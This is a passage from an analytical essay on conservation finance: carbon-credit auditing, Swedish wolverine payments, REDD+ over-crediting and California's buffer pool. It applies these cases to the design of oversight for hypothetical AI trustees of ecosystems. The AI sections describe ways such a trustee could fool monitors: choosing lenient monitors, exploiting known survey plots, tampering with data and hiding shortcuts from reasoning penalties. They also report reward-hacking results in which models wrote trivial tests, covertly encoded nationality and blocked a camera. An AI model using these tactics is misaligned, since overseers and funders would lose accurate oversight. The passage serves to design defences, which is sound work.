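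Giles and Coglianese blame the structure of the auditing system, since a few careless firms could not account for so many approvals. A strict auditor risks losing the client. Even an auditor who wants to be fair tends to read unclear evidence in the client's favor without noticing, and carbon projects involve a lot of unclear evidence. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). She also pointed out that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit from more credits, so nobody in the market has a reason to complain about a generous audit.

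Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objected that Giles and Coglianese had picked 95 projects they already knew were overstated, out of 2,485 on the registry. Verra also pointed to its new crediting methods and its oversight of auditors. Its *Building on Strengths, Addressing Challenges*, a response to earlier criticisms, said that Verra considers suspending auditors who fail to detect wrongly issued credits. The auditors' trade body, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, answered that auditors check whether a project followed the approved method and the registry's rules, and that issuing the credits is the registry's responsibility.

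Giles and Coglianese deliberately chose 95 bad projects to find out whether a few auditors or many had approved them. They never presented the projects as typical, so Verra's complaint about the sample misses its purpose. But the result is weaker evidence about the effect of how auditors are paid than they suggest. If each project had picked one of the 33 auditors at random, about 31 of the auditors would have been involved. The actual count of 21 is too high to blame on a handful of rogue firms, but it could easily have arisen if every auditor had honestly applied a bad method. Gujarat's trial could separate the effect of payment from that of a bad method because the same firms worked under two systems. A similar trial with carbon auditors would be more informative than another count of their failures.

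The trade body's answer also points to a limit of the Gujarat package, which is that independent monitoring protects only quantities that someone can measure twice. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can recheck a counterfactual. If the approved method allows an inflated baseline, both the auditor and an honest rechecker will pass it. Independent monitoring therefore doesn't solve the separate problem of who sets the baseline.

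### Choosing and paying a trustee's monitor

An AI trustee could benefit from choosing its own monitor without bribing anyone. It could work out which monitor is easiest to fool and hire that one, or design its plans around the weaknesses of the monitor it expects.

Random assignment makes this harder if the monitors have different weaknesses. Suppose there are five monitors, and any sham restoration plan has a 10% chance of getting past each one, independently of the others. A trustee that searches 10,000 sham plans and knows which monitor it will face can expect to find 1,000 that work. If the monitor is chosen at random, a plan is certain to succeed only if it would get past all five. Only one plan in 100,000 would, so the trustee will probably find none.

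But the trustee may accept a plan that isn't certain to work. It can expect to find four or five plans that fool four of the five monitors, each with an 80% chance of success against a monitor drawn at random. For such a plan to lose on average, the penalty for being caught has to be more than four times the gain from success. If all five monitors are copies of the same model, a plan that fools one will also fool the others, so random assignment doesn't help.

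The example assumes that the trustee can predict each monitor's verdict, perhaps because it has copies to practice on. Random assignment therefore works for AI trustees only if the monitors differ in how they work and the trustee cannot practice on them. A pool of field ecologists and two or three unrelated image models would meet the first condition better than five image models from one supplier.

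Payment from a central pool is easy to apply to AI trustees when the monitors are people. The funders can set aside the monitoring money before the trustee receives its budget, so the trustee cannot reward a favorable report or cut the monitoring budget after a critical one. The funders also need to set aside enough money for proper fieldwork. At the old market price in Gujarat, auditors could not afford to take their readings, and an ecologist who is paid too little will assess a marsh from a satellite picture instead of visiting it.

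A fee can't influence monitoring software, but someone decides whether to keep using it. If the trustee's operator replaces every monitor that raises too many alarms, the lenient ones will remain, much as lenient auditors found clients in Gujarat. A body that gains nothing from a good score should decide which monitors to keep.

The accuracy bonus should go to the monitor, and its formula needs care. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues took the auditor's reading minus the recheck, measured in standard deviations, and called this δ. The auditor's error was then

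error = (average δ for water pollutants + average δ for air pollutants) / 2

An inaccurate auditor can still get an error of 0, the score for perfect accuracy, because δ can be positive or negative and opposite mistakes cancel out. Suppose a plant is over the limit for ammonia and far below it for dissolved solids. An auditor could report the ammonia one standard deviation too low and the dissolved solids one standard deviation too high. Both readings would then look legal, and the two mistakes would add up to zero. There is no sign that any auditor in Gujarat did this, but an AI monitor trained to reduce this error might well learn to. Squaring each δ before averaging would keep opposite mistakes from cancelling out.

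### Keeping the trustee away from the sensors

Industrial plants in Gujarat had advance notice of audits, so they could run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterward. This is one reason the unannounced rechecks mattered. An AI trustee with access to the locations of the monitors' cameras and survey plots has the same advantage all year. In a 1,000-hectare forest, for example, 50 survey plots of 0.1 hectares each cover 0.5% of the area. A trustee with their locations could get an excellent score while neglecting the other 99.5%.

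Random rechecks deal with this well, and of the four parts they need the least change. The rechecker draws new plots after the trustee has finished its work for the season and visits them without notice, so the trustee cannot favor the half percent that will be checked. The rechecker should also use separate instruments, because a second program that reads the same satellite feed will repeat any error in the feed. Like the audits, rechecks cover only what people can measure, so they will not reveal a bad choice of indicator.

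AI agents have already interfered with how people score them, so a trustee should also have no power to alter, delete or reprocess the monitor's raw data. But a trustee needs data to do its job, such as gauge readings to manage water levels. One solution is to give the trustee its own sensors and reserve a second set whose readings it never sees. Records from volunteers, such as Dryad's, are harder to protect this way.

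Missing readings also need a rule. Each year of the trial, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the normal audit system. If a camera failed in the most damaged part of a forest, the reported average would likewise improve. Counting a missing reading as a bad one until somebody visits the spot gives the trustee a reason to keep the cameras working.

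### A monitor that trains the trustee

A monitor's findings can go to people, who decide what to do about them, or straight into the trustee's training as a reward or penalty. Human auditors and factory managers also learn from penalties, but training changes an AI model over thousands of attempts and strengthens whatever behavior raised the score.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) shows how this can go wrong with an accident from training one of its language models. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the accident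 as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The model could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and not mentioning it was often enough. The same could happen with a monitor that reads a trustee's work plans. Suppose the monitor lowers the trustee's score whenever a plan says that crews will tend the surveyed plots first. The trustee might learn to spread the work evenly, or it might learn to call those plots "the most accessible" and keep tending them first. In the second case, people would lose the wording that used to warn them. A monitor used as a training signal becomes another measure for the trustee to satisfy, along with canopy cover and the species count.

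This was one accident with one model, and it involved a penalty on words. Words are easy to change, but a trustee cannot alter a field count of orchids by explaining itself differently. Training on rechecked field counts would probably remove some gaming, although it would also favor any gaming that the counts miss. The case for keeping a monitor out of training is strongest when the monitor reads plans and explanations.

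A serious argument against keeping the findings out of training is that monitoring only works when it has consequences. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because bad readings led to penalties, and the extra inspections achieved little because penalties were unlikely. Monitoring will not protect a forest if nobody acts on the findings. But people can act on them without using them in training, by freezing the trustee's budget, sending someone to the site or withdrawing the trustee altogether.

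However, the two uses can be hard to separate. A developer who retrains the trustee after every failed check until a version passes is selecting for versions that pass. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the versions that game their score and none of the versions that don't.

| New versions that game | Versions that fail the check | Chance that a version which passes is gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
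| 99% | 89% | 91% |

The same monitor gives good assurance in one case and almost none in the other. The developer can tell the cases apart by counting the failures, but an outsider who sees only the final version cannot. Developers should therefore have to disclose every version that failed. After a long run of failures, they should look for what is wrong with the objective before they train another version.

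When the trustee is the paying party, these worries about training matter less, and the Gujarat package could be used almost unchanged, because Dryad's contractors are people who might cut corners for money, as the auditors in Gujarat did. A local ecologist chosen by neither Dryad nor the contractor could make unannounced visits to one in five finished jobs, and contractors whose photographs matched what the ecologist found could earn a bonus. If each visit cost $50, the same as Dryad's largest single payment, the visits would add an average of $10 to the cost of each job.

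## Payment for results: forest carbon credits and Sweden's carnivore payments

An inspector can confirm that a contractor cleared one of Dryad's lots, but the prairie may still fail to come back. Much of conservation finance has the same weakness, because governments often pay landowners for actions such as putting up fences or planting trees. Actions are easy to check, and the landowner knows in advance what the job will earn. But the payer bears the whole risk that the work achieves nothing, and the work may be done badly, as *Poor construction, not time, takes its toll on subsidised fences* found for fences meant to keep out large carnivores.

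Under payment for results, the payer buys an outcome, such as a number of young animals or an area of forest still standing, regardless of the actions that led to it (Zabel and Holm-Müller, 2008). According to *Performance Payments for Groups* (Zabel, Bostedt and Engel, 2014), this gives recipients a direct incentive to achieve the outcome and the freedom to find better ways of doing so. That freedom becomes a problem when the recipient is a capable optimizer, because a trick that raises the measured outcome earns as much as a real improvement. Recipients also take on more risk. A landowner paid only for surviving saplings may earn nothing after a drought, even after caring for them well.

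### Sweden's payments for wolverine and lynx births

Sweden's payments for results replaced compensation for damage. In northern Sweden, Indigenous Sámi herders graze reindeer over huge areas, and each wolverine or lynx kills an estimated 40 reindeer a year. Until 1996, herders had to find the carcasses to get compensation. This was a lot of work, and the compensation gave them no reason to leave the predators alive.

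Since 1996, the state has paid herding villages for predator births instead. Each winter and spring, rangers and herders search for dens and females with cubs, and the state pays the village for each birth they document. From 2002 the rate was 200,000 kronor (about $30,000 at the exchange rate Zabel and colleagues used), which was meant to slightly exceed the damage an average predator does in its lifetime. A village receives the same amount however many reindeer it loses, so herders still gain by guarding their animals.

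Wolverines did recover. Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015), in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery*, report that registered births rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012. Some of that increase could reflect more thorough searching, since each den earned a payment. Their stronger evidence comes from 95 adult wolverines with radio transmitters, among which poachers killed about 8% of the females each year and 21% of the males. Males don't seem to be easier targets, since legal hunters in Norway kill roughly equal numbers of each sex.

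This difference was large enough to determine whether the population grew. In a population model, wolverines increased by 6% a year at the observed rates of poaching. If poachers had killed females as often as males, the population would have shrunk by 3% a year.

Persson and colleagues could not separate the effect of the payments from the effect of the searches for dens. Rangers and herders spend March to May around the dens, when poaching is easiest, and their presence may deter poachers. The data from before 1996 are too poor for a comparison over time. Finland is a rough comparison. It has similar reindeer herding but relies on legal protection and compensation for damage, and it has recorded very few wolverine births in its herding area.

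Zabel and colleagues compared 50 Swedish villages. The area of mountain habitat alone explained about three quarters of the variation in wolverine births, and the social factors they measured added little. They concluded that herders mostly let wolverines develop naturally and refrained from poaching. But that is hard to reconcile with the transmitter data, which showed that poachers killed a fifth of adult males every year. The comparison also can't show what the payments achieved, because every village was in the scheme.

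The choice to pay for births probably mattered a great deal, because population growth depends most on breeding females and the payment made those females valuable. A den with cubs in it is also hard to fake. A trustee scored on births might still raise its score in ways that herders had no reason to try, such as feeding females near their dens every winter. That could produce more litters without producing more wolverines that survive on their own.

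### A payment that stayed the same for two decades

*The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments* (Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson, 2026) reports that the recovery has since reversed in Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county. The county had two thirds of Sweden's documented wolverine births in the early 2000s and now has less than one third. Its share fell partly because wolverines have spread south, which is good news.

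The payment meanwhile remained at 200,000 kronor and lost about half its real value. According to the University of York's *One of the world's most famous wildlife coexistence schemes falls short* (2026), the Sámi Parliament calculates that the law requires at least 480,000 kronor, but the government added only 25,000 in 2024. As the scheme succeeded and wolverine numbers grew, more reindeer were killed and herders' costs rose.

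Researchers believe wolverine numbers in Norrbotten have really fallen but don't know by how much, according to the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences' *Crisis for Sweden's celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026). Milder winters leave less snow for tracking, so surveys have probably missed some births. Officials also rejected many clear sightings because of strict documentation rules.

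The rejected sightings suggest that the buyer has a conflict of interest. The Swedish state pays for births and also decides which births count, so it saves money whenever it rejects one. Many herders told the researchers that the state was doing everything it could to avoid paying. Whatever the officials' motives, an AI trustee that pays contractors could have the same conflict. If the trustee's rating depends on how far its budget goes, it benefits from rejecting good work.

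Sweden is now moving to counts of individual wolverines, which laboratories identify from DNA in droppings and urine. These counts depend less on snow, but Jens Persson, who worked on both the 2015 and 2026 studies, warns that protection for females and cubs may weaken once payment no longer depends on births.

### How a forest earns carbon credits

Swedish villages receive money for the births themselves, with no deduction for births that would have happened anyway. Forest carbon credits are supposed to pay only for the difference a project makes. For the first generation of REDD+ projects, the calculation went roughly as follows:

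1. The developer chose a reference area, a stretch of unprotected forest that was supposed to face the same pressures as the project's forest, and measured past deforestation there.
2. A model turned that history into a forecast of how much of the project's forest would disappear without the project. Depending on the method, this could be a simple average, a trend line or a simulation. The forecast was the baseline.
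3. After some years, the developer used satellite images to measure how much forest the project had actually lost.
4. The baseline loss minus the actual loss gave the avoided deforestation, which the developer converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

If a forest of F₀ hectares loses a constant share r of what remains each year, the area left after t years is

F = F₀ × (1 − r)ᵗ

Take an invented project with 100,000 hectares of forest. Its loss rates are close to typical values in the research described below.

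| | Yearly loss | Forest lost in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's forecast without the project | 1.1% | 5,380 hectares |
| Similar unprotected forest over the same years | 0.4% | 1,984 hectares |
| The project's forest | 0.2% | 996 hectares |

The developer claims 5,380 − 996 = 4,384 hectares. The comparison with similar forest supports only 1,984 − 996 = 988 hectares, so the claim is 4.4 times as large as it should be. If each hectare holds 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer is claiming 1.75 million credits when about 395,000 are justified.

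The project did halve the rate of deforestation. But when little forest is being lost, a small change in the forecast has a large effect on the claim. Raising the baseline from 0.4% to 0.5% a year would add 491 hectares to the claim, half of what the project actually saved.

### What 44 projects achieved

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of REDD+ projects. The evaluations covered 44 projects, 45% of those producing credits by 2020. They compared each project with similar unprotected forest and measured what had happened in both.

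In one of the methods, a computer samples squares of the project's forest 30 meters across. It pairs each square with an unprotected one in the same country and type of ecosystem, with similar elevation, slope, travel time to a town and history of forest loss. It repeats the matching 100 times with different samples and compares how much forest the project squares and their unprotected matches lost.

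By these comparisons, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation. Yet together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). For the average project, the ratio was 4.1. The overall ratio is higher mainly because the projects that issued the most credits overstated their results the most. Without the nine largest issuers, it falls to about 4.0. The average also leaves out projects that seemed to have saved no forest, since they have no meaningful ratio.

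Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had saved more forest than they claimed. Julia Jones, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Cambridge that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'." This is true of most of the 44 projects. But a company that used the credits to offset its emissions still emitted far more than the projects prevented, so a partly successful project could leave the climate worse off.

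Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, reached a somewhat more favorable result for 52 projects in 12 countries. Their 13.2% figure, which Eos reported, means that about one credit in 7.6 had support, well within Swinfield and colleagues' range of uncertainty. Only 19% of projects met their reported targets. The two studies are not independent, because the 2026 synthesis includes Tang's estimates for 37 projects.

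### Hand-picked reference areas and forecasts

Swinfield and colleagues were able to map the reference areas of 17 projects. These areas tended to be easier to reach and less forested than the projects themselves, and both traits usually mean more clearing. For one project in Peru, travel time averaged 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the project. Across the 17 projects, the typical reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year, compared with 0.41% in the matched forest. With so few projects, this difference could be due to chance.

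To see where the exaggeration came from, the researchers replaced the parts of the independent estimate one at a time with those the projects had used.

| Calculation | Median avoided deforestation per year |
|---|---|
| Matched forest compared with the project, both measured with public satellite data | 0.18% |
| The same, with the project's own figure for its forest | 0.20% |
| The project's reference area in place of the matched forest | 0.64% |
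| Losses in the reference area scaled down to what the project's own maps would probably show | 0.35% |
| The project's official claim, including its forecast | 0.95% |

The choice of reference area added 57% of the gap between 0.18% and 0.95%. The scaling then removed 37%, and the last step, which Swinfield and colleagues attribute to forecasting, added 78%. They stress that this split is very uncertain. The projects had not published deforestation rates for their reference areas, so the scaling is a guess based on how their maps compared with public data elsewhere. Without the scaling, forecasting still accounts for 40% of the gap.

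Developers could also choose between several approved methods. For four projects, one of these methods gave results that did not differ significantly from the independent estimates. The rules therefore allowed a reasonable baseline, but developers and certifiers both had a financial reason to prefer a higher one.

An AI trustee would exploit that choice more thoroughly. In the example above, similar forest loses 0.4% a year. Suppose loss rates in the permitted reference areas are normally distributed around this figure, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. A developer who tries ten areas and reports the one with the highest loss would get a baseline of about 0.63% on average, and would claim 2.1 times what the project saved. A trustee that tries 1,000 would get about 0.89% and claim 3.4 times what the project saved, without using a forecasting model.

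### The objection about satellite data

Some people in the carbon industry reject these findings. They argue that the global maps independent researchers use miss deforestation that the projects' own locally trained maps detect. If the global maps miss clearing in the comparison forest, the projects will seem to have saved less forest than they did.

Swinfield and colleagues tested this on the forests of 36 projects. The public European dataset showed a median deforestation rate of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the projects' maps. One possible reason is that the public data record every disturbance, while the projects usually compared images from two dates and could miss forest that had been cleared and regrown in between. Under a broader definition of forest, the difference was no longer significant.

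This answers most of the objection. However, the test covers only the projects' own forests, and the objection depends mainly on clearing that the maps miss in unprotected forest. The projects rarely published the figures needed to check that. The objection would hold only if the public data detected clearing well inside projects but poorly in similar forest outside them, which seems unlikely.

A better reason for caution is that the matched forest may differ from the project's forest in ways nobody measured. For example, the method uses travel time to health care as a stand-in for land value, but a town with a hospital may not have a market for timber. According to one of the six evaluations, an unmeasured factor would need several times the influence of the strongest measured one to explain away the over-crediting. This makes the general finding hard to dismiss, but the estimate for any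 single project could still be quite wrong.

### Region-wide baselines and comparison after the fact

Under newer rules, developers no longer choose the reference area. Independent data providers calculate the baseline from average deforestation across a whole region, usually over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement. The data providers gain nothing from a higher baseline, and no one can search for a reference area that would raise it.

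But the baseline is still a forecast that assumes the next few years will resemble the last few. A new road, a change of government or a fall in the price of beef can make it badly wrong. In regions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. Anil Madhavapeddy, a co-author, gives a longer-term example in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026). Fire caused 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its share two decades earlier, and a model fitted to the years 2002 to 2012 could not have predicted that.

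Forecast errors would partly cancel out if regions joined at random, but governments may join selectively. They gain most from joining when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, because they would then receive credits for that decline. A capable optimizer that chose which forests to enroll would make this problem worse, because it should be good at predicting where forecasts are too high.

Swinfield and colleagues therefore want schemes to issue credits only after comparing the project with similar forest over the same years. If the price of beef falls, clearing slows in both places and the project gets no credits for the slowdown. Developers wouldn't have to wait longer for their credits, since the existing rules already require them to measure their own forest first.

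An AI trustee could still try to game the comparison. Suppose loggers would have cleared 100 hectares of its forest, but the trustee gets them to clear 100 hectares of the comparison forest instead. The trustee's forest loses 100 hectares less and the comparison forest loses 100 more, so the trustee appears to have saved 200 hectares when it has saved none. The matching method makes this difficult by choosing its squares from land up to 2,000 kilometers away and excluding everything within 5 kilometers of a project. As with field rechecks, an evaluator should choose the squares only after the trustee has finished its work.

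Madhavapeddy also argues that forest credits are far too cheap, at roughly $5 to $15 a tonne, and that a fair price would remove the pressure to inflate them. Higher prices would help honest developers cover their costs, but they would also make each false credit worth more. A trustee rewarded for every credit would still have a reason to inflate them, because it has no costs to cover and no limit on how much reward it seeks.

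### Why AI researchers are wary of rewarding results

Conservation schemes began paying for results because paying for actions had funded too many that did no good. Much AI safety research has moved in the opposite direction, toward giving feedback on the steps an AI takes. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards over many attempts. Rewarding only the final result also makes the model more likely to use methods that nobody foresaw or would have accepted.

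Some of these routes consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, a trustee might earn its reward from a forest survey in year five. In year one it builds an access path. In year three the surveyors place their plots near the path, where they are easy to reach. The trustee then concentrates its work along the path and gets an excellent score. It need not have planned this, because over many training runs the high score in year five would reinforce the choice of path in year one.

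Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to break that link. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action that maximizes its present reward plus expected later rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," replaces everything after r₁ with a single judgment:

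r₁ + A₁

A₁ is an overseer's estimate, made before the results are known, of how useful the action will be in the long run. The trustee's reward for the access path would then be only what an ecologist thinks a path is worth. The trustee can still work toward distant goals, but it learns to do so only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

### What the MONA experiments found

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but a separate set of good tests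 showed that it wrote better code.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

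In the third, an agent in a simple grid world earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one and stopped. Of the three, this is the most similar to a trustee interfering with its sensors.

In the first two experiments, both versions of the model received the same feedback on each step, so that feedback alone was not enough. The difference was that MONA did not let rewards from later steps influence the training of earlier ones.

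The improvement also disappeared when the overseer's approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the score it received served as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to hint at nationality again. The same problem could affect ecosystems, because developers may well want to train a trustee in a computer simulation of its forest. If approval of each plan depends on the canopy cover the simulation predicts, the trustee is again learning from results, and it can also exploit mistakes in the simulation.

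These were small experiments with a model much weaker than those of late 2026, and the researchers had told it to program badly so that it had something to learn. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as a misleading sentence in a work plan that wins an ecologist's approval. Feedback on steps can go wrong too, as it did in Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon, where a penalty on written reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

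Another drawback is that a trustee can learn only what its overseers can recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an AI trained this way would have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert Go players before it turned out to be brilliant. The loss could be serious in restoration, where ecologists often can't predict what will work. But everyone accepts the rules that decide who wins at Go, whereas a high score on canopy cover can't show that a restoration plan that baffles ecologists is brilliant, because a eucalyptus plantation could score well too.

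### Measuring results without training on them

Paying for results in conservation lets the buyer learn what happened and motivates the seller. With an AI trustee, these two functions can be separated. People can judge the trustee by comparing its forest with similar forest, and train it using ecologists' approval of each season's plan.

The separation can't be complete. Ecologists will approve different plans after they see how earlier ones turned out, and they should, because otherwise they would never learn that seedlings die on a certain slope. A workable rule is to fix each plan's grade before anyone knows its result and never change it afterward. The trustee can then learn general lessons through the ecologists' judgment, but it isn't directly rewarded for the steps that led to a high survey score. The rule stops offering this protection if the ecologists begin to approve whatever scored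 well last time.

The measurements will also be too noisy to judge a single trustee quickly. Of the 42 REDD+ projects with enough estimates to calculate a confidence interval, only 12 showed a statistically significant fall in deforestation, though most of the 42 probably did some good. A trustee with one forest could look excellent or useless by luck. Funders could learn more by running the same trustee in many places and judging its average result, as long as they count the places where it failed.

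Payment for results transfers more easily when the trustee pays, because the payments then motivate people. Dryad could pay for native plants that are still alive the following summer, in addition to photographs of finished work. A contractor has far fewer ways to fake a living plant than an optimizer has to raise a score. But contractors need income before then, and they could lose pay because of a dry summer. Dryad could pay most of the fee for the work and the rest for surviving plants, which would leave contractors with some of the risk. Comparing survival rates with those on similar lots nearby would keep them from losing money because of the weather.

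## Permanence: California's insurance pool for forest carbon

A native plant that survives its first summer on one of Dryad's lots may still die in its tenth. By then Dryad has paid the contractor, and nobody has a reason to replace the plant. Forest carbon credits have the same problem on a larger scale. A landowner sells credits today for carbon in living trees, and the buyer uses them to justify burning fossil fuel. If the forest burns in 2040, its carbon joins the buyer's emissions in the air. The landowner may have spent the money by then, so permanence rules make someone cover the loss.

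California has the most demanding permanence rule. Its carbon market requires polluters to hand in a permit for each tonne they emit, but they can use a limited number of offsets instead, mostly from forests across the United States. State law requires offsets to be permanent but doesn't define the word, so the state's air regulator set a minimum of 100 years. Private standards usually require 20 to 40. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuel affects the atmosphere for hundreds to thousands of years, so even a forest that stands for a century doesn't fully compensate for the emissions.

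### How the pool works

California treats deliberate and accidental losses differently. An owner who fells too many trees has to replace the lost credits. If a wildfire, storm or pest outbreak kills the trees, the regulator cancels credits from a common reserve called the buffer pool, one for each tonne lost, up to the number the project received. A fire caused by the owner's negligence doesn't count as accidental.

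Every project gives part of its credits to the pool, according to its risks:

| Risk | Share of the project's credits |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% |
| Disease and insects | 3% |
| Wind, ice, floods and other natural disasters | 3% |
| Bankruptcy, overharvesting and other financial or management failures | 1–9% |

Any credit in the pool can cover any accidental loss, so fires can use up credits that projects contributed for disease. In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, Badgley, Chay and colleagues (2022) looked for an analysis that justified the contribution rates and found none. A forest in upstate New York contributes credits for wildfire risk at the same rates as one in the arid West. A trustee choosing which forests to enroll would therefore have no reason to avoid the driest ones, and would have a good reason to seek them out if the land was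 cheap.

### A century's fire reserve in under ten years

By January 2022, the regulator had issued 231.5 million offset credits of all kinds, and forest projects had contributed 31.0 million credits to the pool. About 6 million of those were set aside to cover wildfire losses for 100 years.

Badgley and colleagues compared wildfire maps with project boundaries and found six projects with significant damage. The regulator had already verified losses of 1.1 million credits for two of them, and the researchers estimated losses for the other four. For two of those four, they used US Forest Service maps, based on satellite data, of the share of trees a fire killed. No such maps existed for the last two, so they used tree death rates from earlier fires in similar forests.

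The low estimate assumed the fewest tree deaths consistent with the maps and a lot of salvage logging, which keeps some carbon in lasting wood products. It also ignored carbon lost from trees that were already dead. The high estimate relaxed all of these assumptions. Fire losses in less than a decade came to between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits, or 95% to 114% of the wildfire reserve.

These estimates seem cautious. Badgley and colleagues estimated that three of the projects lost 4.3 to 5.5 million tonnes in the 2020 and 2021 fires. The Climate Trust, which was more hopeful about the pool's future, had estimated 6.8 million.

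Disease could do similar damage. Twenty projects held 14.2 million tonnes of carbon in tanoak, a tree that sudden oak death, an invasive disease, kills in large numbers. If the disease killed half the tanoak in the ten cooler projects and none elsewhere, the loss would use up 82% of the reserve for all diseases and insects. If it killed 80% of the tanoak in all twenty, the loss would use up 159%. Unlike the fire losses, these are scenarios, but the disease had already reached one of the projects and was within 50 kilometers of all the others.

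The pool also covers less of the forests' carbon than its contribution rates suggest. Projects earn credits only for carbon above a baseline, but a fire burns the carbon below the baseline too, and all of it counts as a loss. In a study of 74 projects, the pool's share was 16.8% of the credits, equal to only 4.5% of the carbon in the trees. The credits covered 27% of that carbon, so a fire that released about a quarter of a typical project's carbon could cancel all the credits the project had earned.

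### The pool in 2025 and 2026

Official figures later confirmed that the pool was shrinking. It lost more than 3.4 million credits in one quarter and 0.97 million in the next (Badgley 2024, *California's shrinking buffer pool*). By September 2025, the regulator reported 28.3 million credits in the pool. *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley 2025) estimated that wildfire had by then consumed almost 40% of the pool, twice the share set aside for fire.

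The official balance still left out the Lionshead Fire, which had burned through an Oregon project five years earlier. Counting it would have made the pool about 10% smaller. The regulator had told CarbonPlan, the nonprofit where Badgley works, that the project had reported its loss properly but that the information was not public for technical reasons.

More projects burned in July 2026. Badgley (2026) reported in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* that a fire in Oregon had already covered over half of the Opal Mountain project, and that the pool would probably lose more than 500,000 credits as a result, about 2% of what remained. That implies a balance of around 25 million credits. Badgley expected losses at least as large from a second project, in Washington State, which had also burned in 2021.

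The pool is still solvent, and new projects keep contributing credits. The Climate Trust argued that projects in places with less fire, such as coastal Alaska, could rebuild it. But the pool must also insure each new project's credits for a century. New projects strengthen the pool only if they contribute more credits than they are likely to lose, and the contribution rates give little reason to expect that.

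The California Air Resources Board has kept the 100-year commitment. A farm group congratulated it on creating California's first 100-year reporting requirement and warned that companies might stay away. In *Appendix 5*, a collection of replies to comments on its 2026 amendments, the board answered that the requirement was not new. The amendments require anyone selling enrolled land to tell the buyer about the credits issued and the duties that come with them.

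The amendments also limit what the pool covers. After a fire, a project has to use methods that are more likely to overstate than understate the carbon still standing, which makes the loss look smaller. The regulator wants to avoid cancelling credits because of statistical noise. Developers, who benefit when the pool covers more, objected that this bias leaves real losses uncounted. They are right that the lost carbon warms the planet whether or not the pool covers it.

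Slow losses are especially hard to claim. A beetle or fungus may kill a few trees a year for 20 years. Developers say a full forest survey costs $100,000 or more, so they asked to combine several years of deaths in one claim. The California Air Resources Board refused, because its accounts cover one reporting period at a time and the cause of old deaths is hard to verify. The pool may therefore never cover some losses from sudden oak death. The new rules should help the pool last, but partly by leaving landowners or the atmosphere with losses it might otherwise have covered.

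SB 840, a state law, requires the regulator to report to the legislature on the offsets by December 31, 2026, according to slides by Mason (2026) for a Climate Center webinar. Mason also complains that the forest rules have not had a scientific update in a decade.

### When losses come together

Even a pool with the right average contribution can fail if many projects burn at once. Suppose 100 projects of equal size each have a 10% chance of burning down during their commitment. On average 10 will burn, and the pool holds enough credits to replace 20. Whether that is enough depends on how the fires are linked:

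| How fires strike | Average number of projects lost | Chance of losing more than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each project burns or survives independently | 10 | 0.08% |
| Ten regions, with all 10 projects in a region burning together | 10 | 7% |
| Four regions, with all 25 projects in a region burning together | 10 | 34% |

An insurer who looked only at the average would consider the three pools equally safe. California's losses were much closer to the linked cases than to the independent ones, because the 2020 and 2021 fire seasons caused about four fifths of the wildfire losses that Badgley and colleagues counted.

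A pool that insured the work of AI trustees could face losses in many forests at once, even in good weather. If copies of one model managed 100 forests and the model misclassified a beetle as harmless, the beetle could spread in all 100, even if the forests were scattered across a continent. The insurer would have to limit how many forests depended on the same model, or hold a much larger reserve.

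### Withheld credit and later liability compared

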